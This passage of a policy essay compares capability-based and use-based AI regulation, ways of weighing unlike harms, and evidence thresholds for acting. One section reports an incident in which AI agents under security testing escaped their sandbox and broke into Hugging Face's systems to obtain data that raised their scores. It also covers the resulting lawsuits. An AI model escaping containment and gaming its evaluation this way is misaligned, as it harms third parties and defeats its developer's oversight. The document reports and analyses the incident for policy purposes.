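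Although Frazier calls privacy inference a genuine leap, he proposes nothing to address it. His proposals are controls on biological design tools, autonomous systems and high-risk computing, along with programmes for biodefence and infrastructure. He probably leaves privacy out because he frames the whole test around security, where the danger is a malicious attacker. A retailer that works out who is pregnant is not attacking anyone in that sense. Anyone applying the test must therefore still make an ethical judgement about which harms count, including whether a loss of privacy is a threat or merely a nuisance.

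### Liberty, benefits and distrust of regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think some arguments for AI safety laws rely on such beliefs. They add that a ban on releasing a model burdens a company that has hurt nobody to stop criminals who might use the model to hurt people.

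Supporters of regulating uses draw their precedents from earlier disputes about publishing. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime, so Congress regulated conduct instead of information.

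These are good reasons to be wary of restricting research and publication, but they do not settle whether such restrictions are fair. Explosives dealers need a licence even if they have never harmed anyone, and few people think this is unfair to them. Whether it is fair to restrict an innocent developer therefore depends on whether the model is more like encryption software or more like explosives, which depends largely on its capabilities.

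Removing an AI capability to prevent fraud also denies its benefits to honest users, whereas a rule against fraud does not. Narayanan and Kapoor think this loss would be especially harmful in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same tools as attackers.

Frazier also worries about fairness to small developers. He thinks broad AI rules protect incumbents, because large companies can afford compliance departments and small ones usually cannot. He would leave "boring AI", such as educational tutors and scheduling software for hospitals, to existing law. Legislators can address much of his concern about small developers with a compute threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, far more than a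 small firm can afford.

Rules on use may be harder on small firms, because they apply to every clinic and recruiter that deploys a model. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that inconsistent state requirements could be especially costly for smaller businesses. One of his examples was conflicting laws on online safety, which are rules about use. Rules on use can also be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor note that calling all AI in insurance "high-risk" would treat software that reads scanned forms like software that makes consequential decisions about people.

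Some people also favor regulating uses because they distrust officials with wide discretion. They often prefer laws that define forbidden conduct in advance and leave judges to apply them. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports a use of such discretion in June 2026, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But a legislature can limit discretion and still keep capability rules. Anthropic has since drafted a bill, described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, that would let officials block a model only with a federal judge's order. They would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger that a cyberattack, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control would cause harm above a threshold like SB 53's.

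### When nobody misuses the model

The argument so far has assumed that somebody uses the model, but the Hugging Face break-in had no such user. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when AI agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to get data that would improve their scores. Both companies investigated and found no deliberate attack by a human, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI’s agent escaped its sandbox during a security test* (2026). The model mainly responsible had not been deployed either, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Agents also attacked the software repository RubyGems and Australian government websites, in incidents that came to light after July.

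The July incident is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect a system to prove reliable in unimportant settings before anyone trusts it with important ones. They expect dangerous behaviour in those early settings to lead to a shutdown and redesign, but the agents broke into another company while OpenAI was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that downstream defences work against agents as well as people, and that better security at Hugging Face might have kept the agents out. The disclosed damage was also limited, according to Scientific American. The capability laws did no better, since Bailey says the incident would not have triggered a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York.

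Supporters of use-based rules also reply, more directly, that running a test is conduct. A laboratory that lets a virus escape is responsible for the result even if nobody meant to release it, and a developer that tests hacking agents without proper containment is careless in the same way. On this view, ordinary law can deal with the July incident without a list of dangerous capabilities, because it already punishes negligence.

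American courts may soon show how well that works. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access and is not seeking damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In November, California's attorney general also sued, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state claims the hack was "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). OpenAI calls the first suit "completely without merit" and says the second singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

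Since January 2026, California has barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, but plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the non-profit alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" entered the systems or caused the entry. That wording fits a human hacker much better than a company that did not know what its agents were doing. An argument based on foreseeable harm, like the state's, fits the facts better.

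Foreseeability, however, depends on capabilities. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people had been doing it for years, but that models had now become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. If he is right, precautions that are adequate for a weak model could be negligent for a strong one. To decide how careful OpenAI should have been, a court would need to know what the model could do and what the company knew about it. Capability testing provides that information. Although negligence law can punish a developer afterwards, a developer that wants to avoid negligence has to assess capabilities first.

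The proposed remedies also go beyond rules on use. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Such an order would in effect create a licensing requirement for developing AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US Senate bill that would also go further, combining a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models.

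It is unclear how much responsibility a developer bears when someone misuses its model. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss claims over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept this, a rule against misuse will leave victims able to sue only the criminal, who probably cannot pay. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, argue that nobody has a strong incentive to make a technology safe unless someone is clearly accountable when it goes wrong. They think people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms should both want legislators to settle who is liable.

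### What would show that rules on use are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. They would look at evidence such as how fast organisations adopt AI for consequential tasks, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. Open-weight models make it easier to check who gains more. If an open model reached a level of hacking ability that a frontier developer had restricted, and successful attacks on hospitals did not rise over the following year, that would be good evidence that defences and laws against hacking are enough, while a large and lasting rise would be evidence that they are not.

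The same approach works badly for biological weapons because attacks are so rare. If the chance of a major attack were 5% a year, there would be a 77% chance of five years without one. If AI doubled the annual chance to 10%, the chance of five years without an attack would still be 59%. A regulator who relied on the record of attacks could wait decades to find out whether AI had raised the risk. Supervised trials of the downstream defences would provide better evidence. In these trials, trusted experts try to order dangerous materials and the regulator counts how many suppliers stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend exercises of this kind.

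People who expect AI to become much more capable than its developers would want stronger evidence. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that people can control advanced systems without first aligning them, and rejects giving risks low priority merely because they are speculative. Someone who holds this view would presumably not accept a good safety record so far as enough, since a single failure with a stronger model might be irreversible. They would need to see that containment holds when outside testers give very capable agents every chance to escape, and that developers catch any attempt before it reaches another organisation's systems.

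The California cases are a more immediate test of Frazier's standard. If the courts hold OpenAI responsible and order better containment within a year or so, existing law will have handled a new kind of harm. If they dismiss the claims because no person knowingly broke in, or take so long that several generations of stronger models appear first, there is a case for a new rule by his standard.

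## How unlike harms are compared

Regulators have to compare harms that share no natural unit, whether they write rules for capabilities or for uses. An engineered pandemic kills people, widespread AI-assisted fraud costs them money, and a biased recruitment model treats job applicants unjustly. Regulators in older industries set limits on the risk they will accept. Researchers have asked experts to rate many AI harms on a single scale, and economists convert harms into money. All of these methods depend on ethical choices, some of which can reverse the ranking of harms.

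### Trade-offs in setting an acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to copy their limit on acceptable risk from another industry or country, while some look at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. Regulators rarely work out a limit from first principles. The existing limits differ enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the annual probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million, in a British rule on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in a Swiss rule on fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator would have to decide which limit to copy, and AI may bring benefits unlike those of any other industry. Koessler and colleagues therefore think a systematic cost-benefit analysis may be necessary. It would involve three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost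 of reducing a risk should count, and how to treat uncertainty.

The more good an activity does, the more risk people may reasonably accept from it. Maritime regulators applied this idea by estimating how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then using the same ratio for shipping. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. A university laboratory that used a model to find a new antibiotic might pay the developer only a few hundred dollars in subscriptions. A fraudster's subscription would also count as a benefit.

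A regulator can account for the cost of reducing a risk by setting a looser limit where safety is expensive, but many industries instead use two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. Suppose a developer between the limits could prevent one expected death by spending $5 million on vetting its customers, and another by withholding a model worth $5 billion to its users. It would have to vet the customers but could probably release the model. The advantage of two limits is that cost cannot justify a risk above the upper one.

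Estimates of harms, benefits and costs are uncertain, so any limit will sometimes stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. A regulator who is more worried about letting dangerous models through than about stopping harmless ones should set a stricter limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. The Netherlands limits the annual probability of a nuclear accident that kills ten people to one in 100,000, with limits of one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold. The rule treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as much worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each. This is defensible, since a large accident can overwhelm hospitals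 and destroy a whole community. But people who die in small accidents lose just as much, and a regulator who applied the Dutch rule to AI would give little attention to misuse that kills people a few at a time.

### When the harm happens and whose harm counts

A limit also needs a time period, such as the flight-hour in aviation. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches their business cycle. But a group could take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, and the deaths would then fall outside the period, as would most gradual harms. A longer period includes more of the harm but is harder to assess.

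US nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within a mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. An AI model has no comparable surrounding area, and Koessler and colleagues think its risk limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world. A worldwide limit is hard for a national regulator, which answers to voters in its own country and may have little information about hospitals or power grids abroad.

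The definition of causation also affects whose harm counts. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit that covers only the direct effects of developing, deploying or using a model. It would include people whom a criminal hurts with the model, but not workers who lose their jobs to it. This restriction is practical, because the regulator would otherwise have to trace a huge number of small, indirect effects. But the regulator then ignores the displaced workers before anyone has estimated how much they lost.

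Regulators can also give some people extra protection. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Many regulators set one limit on the risk to any single person, commonly a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, and a separate limit on accidents that kill many people at once. A danger can meet one limit and exceed the other. If everyone on Earth faced a one-in-two-million annual chance of dying in the same disaster, each person's risk would be below the individual limit, yet 4,000 people would die each year on average.

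### What 272 experts judged most severe

The June 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put a wide range of AI harms on one scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

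The experts considered 24 risks, including weapons, fraud, discrimination, environmental harm and competition between developers. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. The severity scale covers ten areas of harm. The table shows four, and the other six are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment and loss of privacy.

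| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most limited restrictions | At most minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
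| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Abolition of rights, affecting millions across continents | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

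The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
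|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with mitigations, they put every risk above 5% and five above 10%. Those five were environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), dangerous capabilities, weapons, and power centralisation.

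The intervals overlap so much that the order of the top five means little. They also show only how uncertain the panel's average is, not how likely the experts are to be right. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting. Many rated the dangers they had chosen to study, which may make them more worried than other people. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe, with around 800 million deaths. The figure for environmental harm is probably the least reliable of those above 10%, because only 34 experts claimed to know the subject.

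The study does not rank capabilities, which is a bigger difficulty for a regulator choosing between them. It gives a single rating to "dangerous capabilities", an entry that includes weapons development, cyberattack, persuasion, deception and AI research. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both that entry and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competitive dynamics is not a capability. The results support paying attention to dangerous capabilities as a group, but an agency cannot use them to decide whether to hire a virologist or a specialist in manipulation.

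The second scenario offers only limited evidence about where regulation would do the most good. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by about ten percentage points, as much as for dangerous capabilities, and the chance from misaligned AI falls by eight. But the researchers deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so each expert may have imagined different policies. A risk that starts high also has more room to fall. The researchers also did not ask what any measure would cost, so the results are little help in weighing safety against cost.

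The experts also considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and the information, finance and national security sectors more vulnerable than others. They gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers call disagreement about vulnerability largely factual and disagreement about responsibility largely ethical. For example, more data will not settle how much blame a cloud provider deserves for what its customers do.

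### What the experts worried about

In a separate question, every expert saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If the experts had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. This suggests some agreement, but almost three-quarters of the panel didn't pick even the top risk.

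Weapons and power centralisation ranked near the top for both expert concern and severity, which is some reason to take them seriously. Other risks ranked very differently on the two measures. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity.

Part of the gap may come from differences in who answered each question. Only people who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity, but anyone could name it as a concern, and people may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field. The researchers also suggest that the experts cared about things the severity scale did not fully capture. That seems likely for overreliance. A man who gives up his friends for a chatbot has lost something important, even though he has not been injured or robbed and nobody has violated his rights. A regulator who relied only on the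 severity ranking would probably miss that kind of harm.

### What the scale left out

AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, but none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems. The researchers told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate, which many found difficult. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk was nothing, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming ever. Another expert was rating something different, and worried mainly that people would make bad decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems could suffer. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn that its low ratings do not mean experts consider it unimportant. However, the claim that all 24 risks exceed 5% still includes it.

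The scale also leaves out animals, except as part of the environment. It counts the extinction of a species or the collapse of an ecosystem, but not the pain of individual animals. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters a great deal could not use it to record, for example, that AI had made factory farming cheaper and more widespread.

The researchers also doubt whether the harms listed at each level are equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million at the same level. The same problem occurs at the lower levels, where an authoritarian takeover is grouped with a loss of $100 million, which a large company could survive, and election interference with a loss of $10,000. Few people would accept these comparisons if asked directly. The top level also has no upper limit, so an attack that kills two million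 people gets the same score as human extinction.

The researchers say some imprecision is unavoidable when one scale covers so many kinds of harm, and they are probably right. They adjusted the scale after testing it on six experts, and they suggest a separate study to agree on better descriptions. But agreeing on them would require deciding how many deaths are as bad as the loss of democracy in one country, which is an ethical question. Averaging the answers of 272 specialists would show what those specialists believe, and other people could reasonably disagree.

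### The value of a life in each threshold

Several definitions of catastrophe give both a number of deaths and an amount of money. Dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied value per death, which can be compared with the values governments use openly.

US agencies put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death, which they call the value of a statistical life. The Environmental Protection Agency explains it with a group of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, for a measure that would prevent one death among them over the next year. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of one statistical life in this example. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The Department of Health and Human Services' current central estimate is $14.1 million in 2025 dollars (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis,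 2026*).

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Implied value | Compared with $14.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert study, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | About 1/140 |
| California and New York laws | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million | Roughly 7 times |

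The state laws come fairly close to the official value. The figure for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are vague. For example, 5,000 deaths and $200 billion would give $40 million. Where a definition counts injuries as well as deaths, the result is a value per casualty, and the implied value of a death alone would presumably be higher.

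These figures are exchange rates only if lawmakers meant the two amounts in each definition to be equally grave. They may have wanted two separate triggers, each at a level that seemed high enough. In practice, the laws do not convert one kind of harm into the other. Suppose a model attacks a power grid on its own, killing 40 people and destroying $900 million of property. At $20 million a death, the total harm is $1.7 billion, but the attack meets neither of California's conditions. A regulator who wanted to trade deaths against money would add the two together.

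The expert study's figure is even less likely to be a considered judgement. The financial threshold for catastrophe was $10 billion in pilot tests, but the researchers raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. If the deaths threshold stayed the same, this change raised the implied value of a life from $10,000 to $100,000 for a reason unrelated to the value of life. The other levels imply different values, about $1 million per casualty at the "substantial" level and $10,000 per death at the top of the "severe" level.

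Still, the low financial threshold affects how people should read the results. One expert wrote that AI scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", which is presumably $100 billion spread over five years. On that reading, millions of small frauds add up to a catastrophe even though nobody dies. Other experts may have been thinking of a pandemic. The 10% figures are therefore not estimates of the chance of a million deaths, and a regulator should not compare them with a law whose threshold a single incident must meet.

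Official values also change for reasons other than new evidence about what people will pay. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* describes 2003 White House guidance that the value of a statistical life should not vary by age. In 2024, Consumer Product Safety Commission guidance valued children's lives at twice the adult figure, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew the guidance in February, citing problems with its evidence, a risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulation. Whether a child's death is worse than an adult's also matters for AI, for example when a regulator compares chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves with attacks on companies.

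An agency can also leave a harm unvalued. In January 2026, EPA announced that it would stop putting a monetary value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, because the estimates were too uncertain. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) describes the result as giving those effects no monetary value in the analysis behind a deregulatory decision. Uncertainty is a poor reason to leave them out, since their true value is very unlikely to be zero. An AI regulator can easily leave out discrimination or lost privacy in the same way if it adds up only the harms that have a monetary value.

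### How the ranking changes

To take an example with invented figures, suppose a regulator has to choose which of three capabilities to address first. Capability A carries a 0.5% chance of a biological attack that kills one million people. Capability B carries a 20% chance of a cyberattack that costs $50 billion. Capability C will certainly lead employers to reject ten million job applicants because of their ethnicity, but will kill nobody.

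On average, A causes 5,000 deaths (0.5% of one million) and B costs $10 billion (20% of $50 billion). The two are equally bad if preventing a death is valued at $2 million ($10 billion divided by 5,000), and A comes first if the value is higher.

| Value of a death | Expected harm from A | Expected harm from B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (expert study) | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | B |
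| $2 million | $10 billion | $10 billion | Equal |
| $14.1 million (official US value) | $70.5 billion | $10 billion | A |
| $20 million (state laws) | $100 billion | $10 billion | A |

The Dutch rule implies that large disasters are worse than their death tolls suggest. Someone who agrees would rank A first at a lower dollar value per death. If each death in a million-death disaster counted as much as ten ordinary deaths, the two capabilities would rank equally at $200,000 a death.

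A ranks well ahead under the official value, but other reasonable assumptions could reverse the order. B would rank first if the true chance of the biological attack were below about 0.07%, and experts could easily disagree by that much. B would also rank first if a new rule could prevent 90% of the harm from B but only 10% of the harm from A, because the rule would then avert $9 billion of expected losses from B and about $7 billion from A.

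Timing can matter just as much. Agencies usually discount future benefits, so they give a death prevented in 30 years less weight than one prevented now. At 7% a year, the $14.1 million falls to about $1.9 million, and B comes first if its damage would happen now. But agencies also expect people to become richer and willing to pay more for safety. If the value of a life grew by 1% a year, the discounted figure would be about $2.5 million and A would come first again. Many people would reject the discount altogether because they think a death in 30 years is as bad as one today.

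The expert study's average severity gives a different order, with C first and A last. A has a 0.5% chance of level 5 and, if harm is otherwise negligible, a 99.5% chance of level 1, so it scores 1.02 out of 5. B's $50 billion falls in a gap in the scale between "severe" and "catastrophic", so B scores either 1.6 or 1.8. C is certain to violate people's rights on a large scale and scores 3 or 4, depending on which column an expert uses. Even if A's probability rose to 10%, with 100,000 expected deaths, it would score only 1.4, still below B.

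This happens because each step up the scale adds only one point, although the harm may be 100 or 1,000 times greater. Ranking by average severity therefore tends to place likely, moderate harms above unlikely, enormous ones. The study's probabilities of catastrophe are a better guide to expected deaths, although they have the problems with money and deaths described above.

To compare C with the others in money, the regulator would need to put a price on being rejected because of one's ethnicity. If that price is more than $1,000 a person, C is worse than B. If it is more than about $7,000, C is also worse than A, using the official value of a life. Neither sum is large for a lost job. But the applicants might say that no payment makes the discrimination acceptable, and they have a point if rights limit what anyone may do for other people's benefit.

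A rights-based view may put C first for another reason. Suppose the regulator compares each person's complaint instead of adding everyone's losses together. If A's victims could be anyone on Earth, each person's chance of dying is about one in 1.6 million. If that is the chance per year, it is within the limit many regulators accept for an individual. But each of the applicants rejected under C is certain to suffer an injustice, so they have the strongest individual complaint.

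One reply is that if the attack does happen, a million people will have a far stronger complaint than anyone who missed out on a job. They also had a right to life, and it is little comfort that they had been likely to survive. The argument for C is weaker still if the attack would hit one city of ten million people. Each resident would then have a one-in-2,000 chance of dying, which is higher than the one-in-10,000 annual risk that Britain's nuclear regulator treats as unacceptable.

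Someone who takes rights seriously could also refuse to rank A and C together. Employers have no right to reject people because of their ethnicity, so the regulator should forbid it wherever it ranks. The regulator would then use the ranking only to divide money between enforcing that ban and testing models for biological risks.

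## How much evidence a capability needs before it is regulated

The rankings so far were made as if each probability were known. In practice, a regulator has test results, expert opinion and perhaps a trial or two, which seldom settle whether a model is dangerous. The regulator will let some dangerous models reach the public if it demands strong evidence, and will restrict some harmless ones if it accepts weak evidence. How much evidence it should require therefore depends partly on how bad each mistake would be.

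### Value judgements in weighing evidence

Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so someone has to decide when it is strong enough. He said that accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires much better evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

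Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. On this view, a laboratory might tell a regulator that there is a 20% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon. The regulator might then block public release but let a vaccine institute use the model, and the laboratory would not need an opinion about either decision. This division of labour is attractive because it leaves such decisions to a government that voters can remove, rather than to unelected virologists.

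Rudner had anticipated this objection in his 1953 paper, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. Jeffrey could answer that people can have degrees of belief without accepting any further claim about them. In 2000, Heather Douglas gave the more practical reply that scientists make value judgements long before anyone calculates a probability. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at liver slides from rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, and a regulator who sees only the totals will not know that the pathologist made that choice.

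AI testers make a similar choice when they set the score at which a test flags a model as dangerous. OpenAI wants tests with high precision (few flagged models are harmless) and high recall (few dangerous models are missed). For any given test, raising one usually lowers the other. If ten out of 100 models are dangerous, for example, a low threshold might flag nine of them along with 30 harmless models, while a higher threshold might flag six dangerous models and five harmless ones. The low threshold catches three more dangerous models but raises 25 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a dangerous model is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. Testers who choose between these thresholds are making that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

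Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because testers who publish their raw scores, pass marks and margins of error let a regulator with different values redo the calculation. Douglas also limits the role of values. The consequences of a mistake can justify asking for more evidence, but nobody should believe a product is safe because they want to launch it on time.

### A simple rule for when to act

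Let p be the chance that a capability causes some harm if nobody regulates it, and L the size of that harm. Let r be the share of the expected harm that a rule would prevent, and C the cost of the rule, including the benefits people lose. Then:

expected loss without the rule = pL

expected loss with the rule = C + p(1 − r)L

The rule is worth having when the expected loss with it is smaller, which happens when prL is greater than C. Dividing both sides by rL gives:

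regulate when p > C / (rL)

Suppose a rule would cost $1.5 billion and prevent 30% of a $100 billion harm. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the harm is above $1.5 billion ÷ (0.3 × $100 billion), or 5%. A regulator who is 90% sure the harm won't happen would therefore still be right to act.

L depends on how the regulator values deaths, money and lost rights. If a second regulator gives the same harm twice the weight, her bar is 2.5%. If both regulators put the chance of harm at 4% and agree on every other fact, she will act and her colleague will not. Some arguments about whether the evidence is "sufficient" are probably disagreements about values like this one. The effectiveness of the rule matters just as much. If attackers could easily switch to an open-weight model, the rule might prevent only 5% of the harm, and the bar would rise to 30%.

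The formula uses the probability of harm, but laboratories mostly test for capabilities. Suppose a model with a certain capability would have a 10% chance of leading to the $100 billion harm. The probability of harm then reaches the 5% bar only if the regulator is at least 50% sure that the model has the capability. If the harm were $1 trillion, the bar would be 0.5%, and being 5% sure would be enough. Whether a lack of definitive evidence is a good reason not to regulate a model therefore depends partly on how large the harm could be.

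The formula also leaves out the option of gathering more evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a capability, and that the capability would create a 40% chance of the $100 billion harm. The overall chance of harm is 4%, so on the original figures the regulator should not restrict the model. But if a perfect test showed that the model had the capability, the regulator would restrict it, for an average net gain of $10.5 billion (40% of $30 billion, less the $1.5 billion cost). With a 10% chance of that result, the test is worth up to $1.05 billion, provided the harm doesn't happen before the test is done. So a regulator can reasonably require testing on much weaker evidence than it would need for a restriction.

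Who has to supply the evidence also matters. A developer has a reason not to look for danger if the regulator must show that the chance of harm is above the bar, but it has a reason to test if it must show that the chance is below the bar, as Bengio and colleagues propose with their safety cases. The formula ignores who pays for the rule and who benefits, as well as any rights that no saving could outweigh. It also doesn't settle which capability to put first when several clear the bar and an agency has testers for only one. The agency then has to compare how much harm an hour of the testers' time would prevent on each capability.

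### Acting on forecasts

Some critics distrust any rule that relies on forecasts, because forecasts about technology are often wrong and can support companies' marketing. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar accepts much of this criticism. He recalls predictions that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers and that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions on its own. In his view, the forecasters considered what the technology could do but neglected how people and institutions would respond.

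Lazar nevertheless defends what he calls anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design. He would mostly limit it to a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI systems and institutions. Within that range, researchers can ask what hazards would follow if a plausible extension of current systems gained a certain ability, without having to predict what will happen. For example, if large platforms supply most of the AI agents that act on people's behalf, those agents will tend to concentrate power, though other forces may prevent it.

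He thinks early action is especially justified where progress is fast, discoveries can reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some influence over them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, would dispute that discoveries reach the public quickly. Lazar answers that a company can add a new model to software that billions of people already use by sending out an update. These conditions fit the formula fairly well, since influence over outcomes raises r, very bad outcomes raise L, and quick release leaves less time to wait for evidence. But they don't determine how probable a hazard has to be to justify early action.

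Lazar's best example is discrimination. Researchers showed early on that careless machine learning would be biased, and he credits them with keeping the actual harm smaller than readers of their work might have feared. That is plausible, but the fears may instead have been exaggerated, and he offers no comparison that would distinguish the two explanations. Any successful precaution raises this problem, which is one reason to collect evidence about capabilities directly instead of waiting for a record of harm.

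Lazar thinks anticipatory ethics is probably a bad strategy in general for technologies that are still far off. In his view, whether it can deal with AI that transforms every part of society depends on whether that AI will resemble present systems and arrive in a world much like today's. He thinks it will, but accepts that experts reasonably disagree.

### Biological assistance

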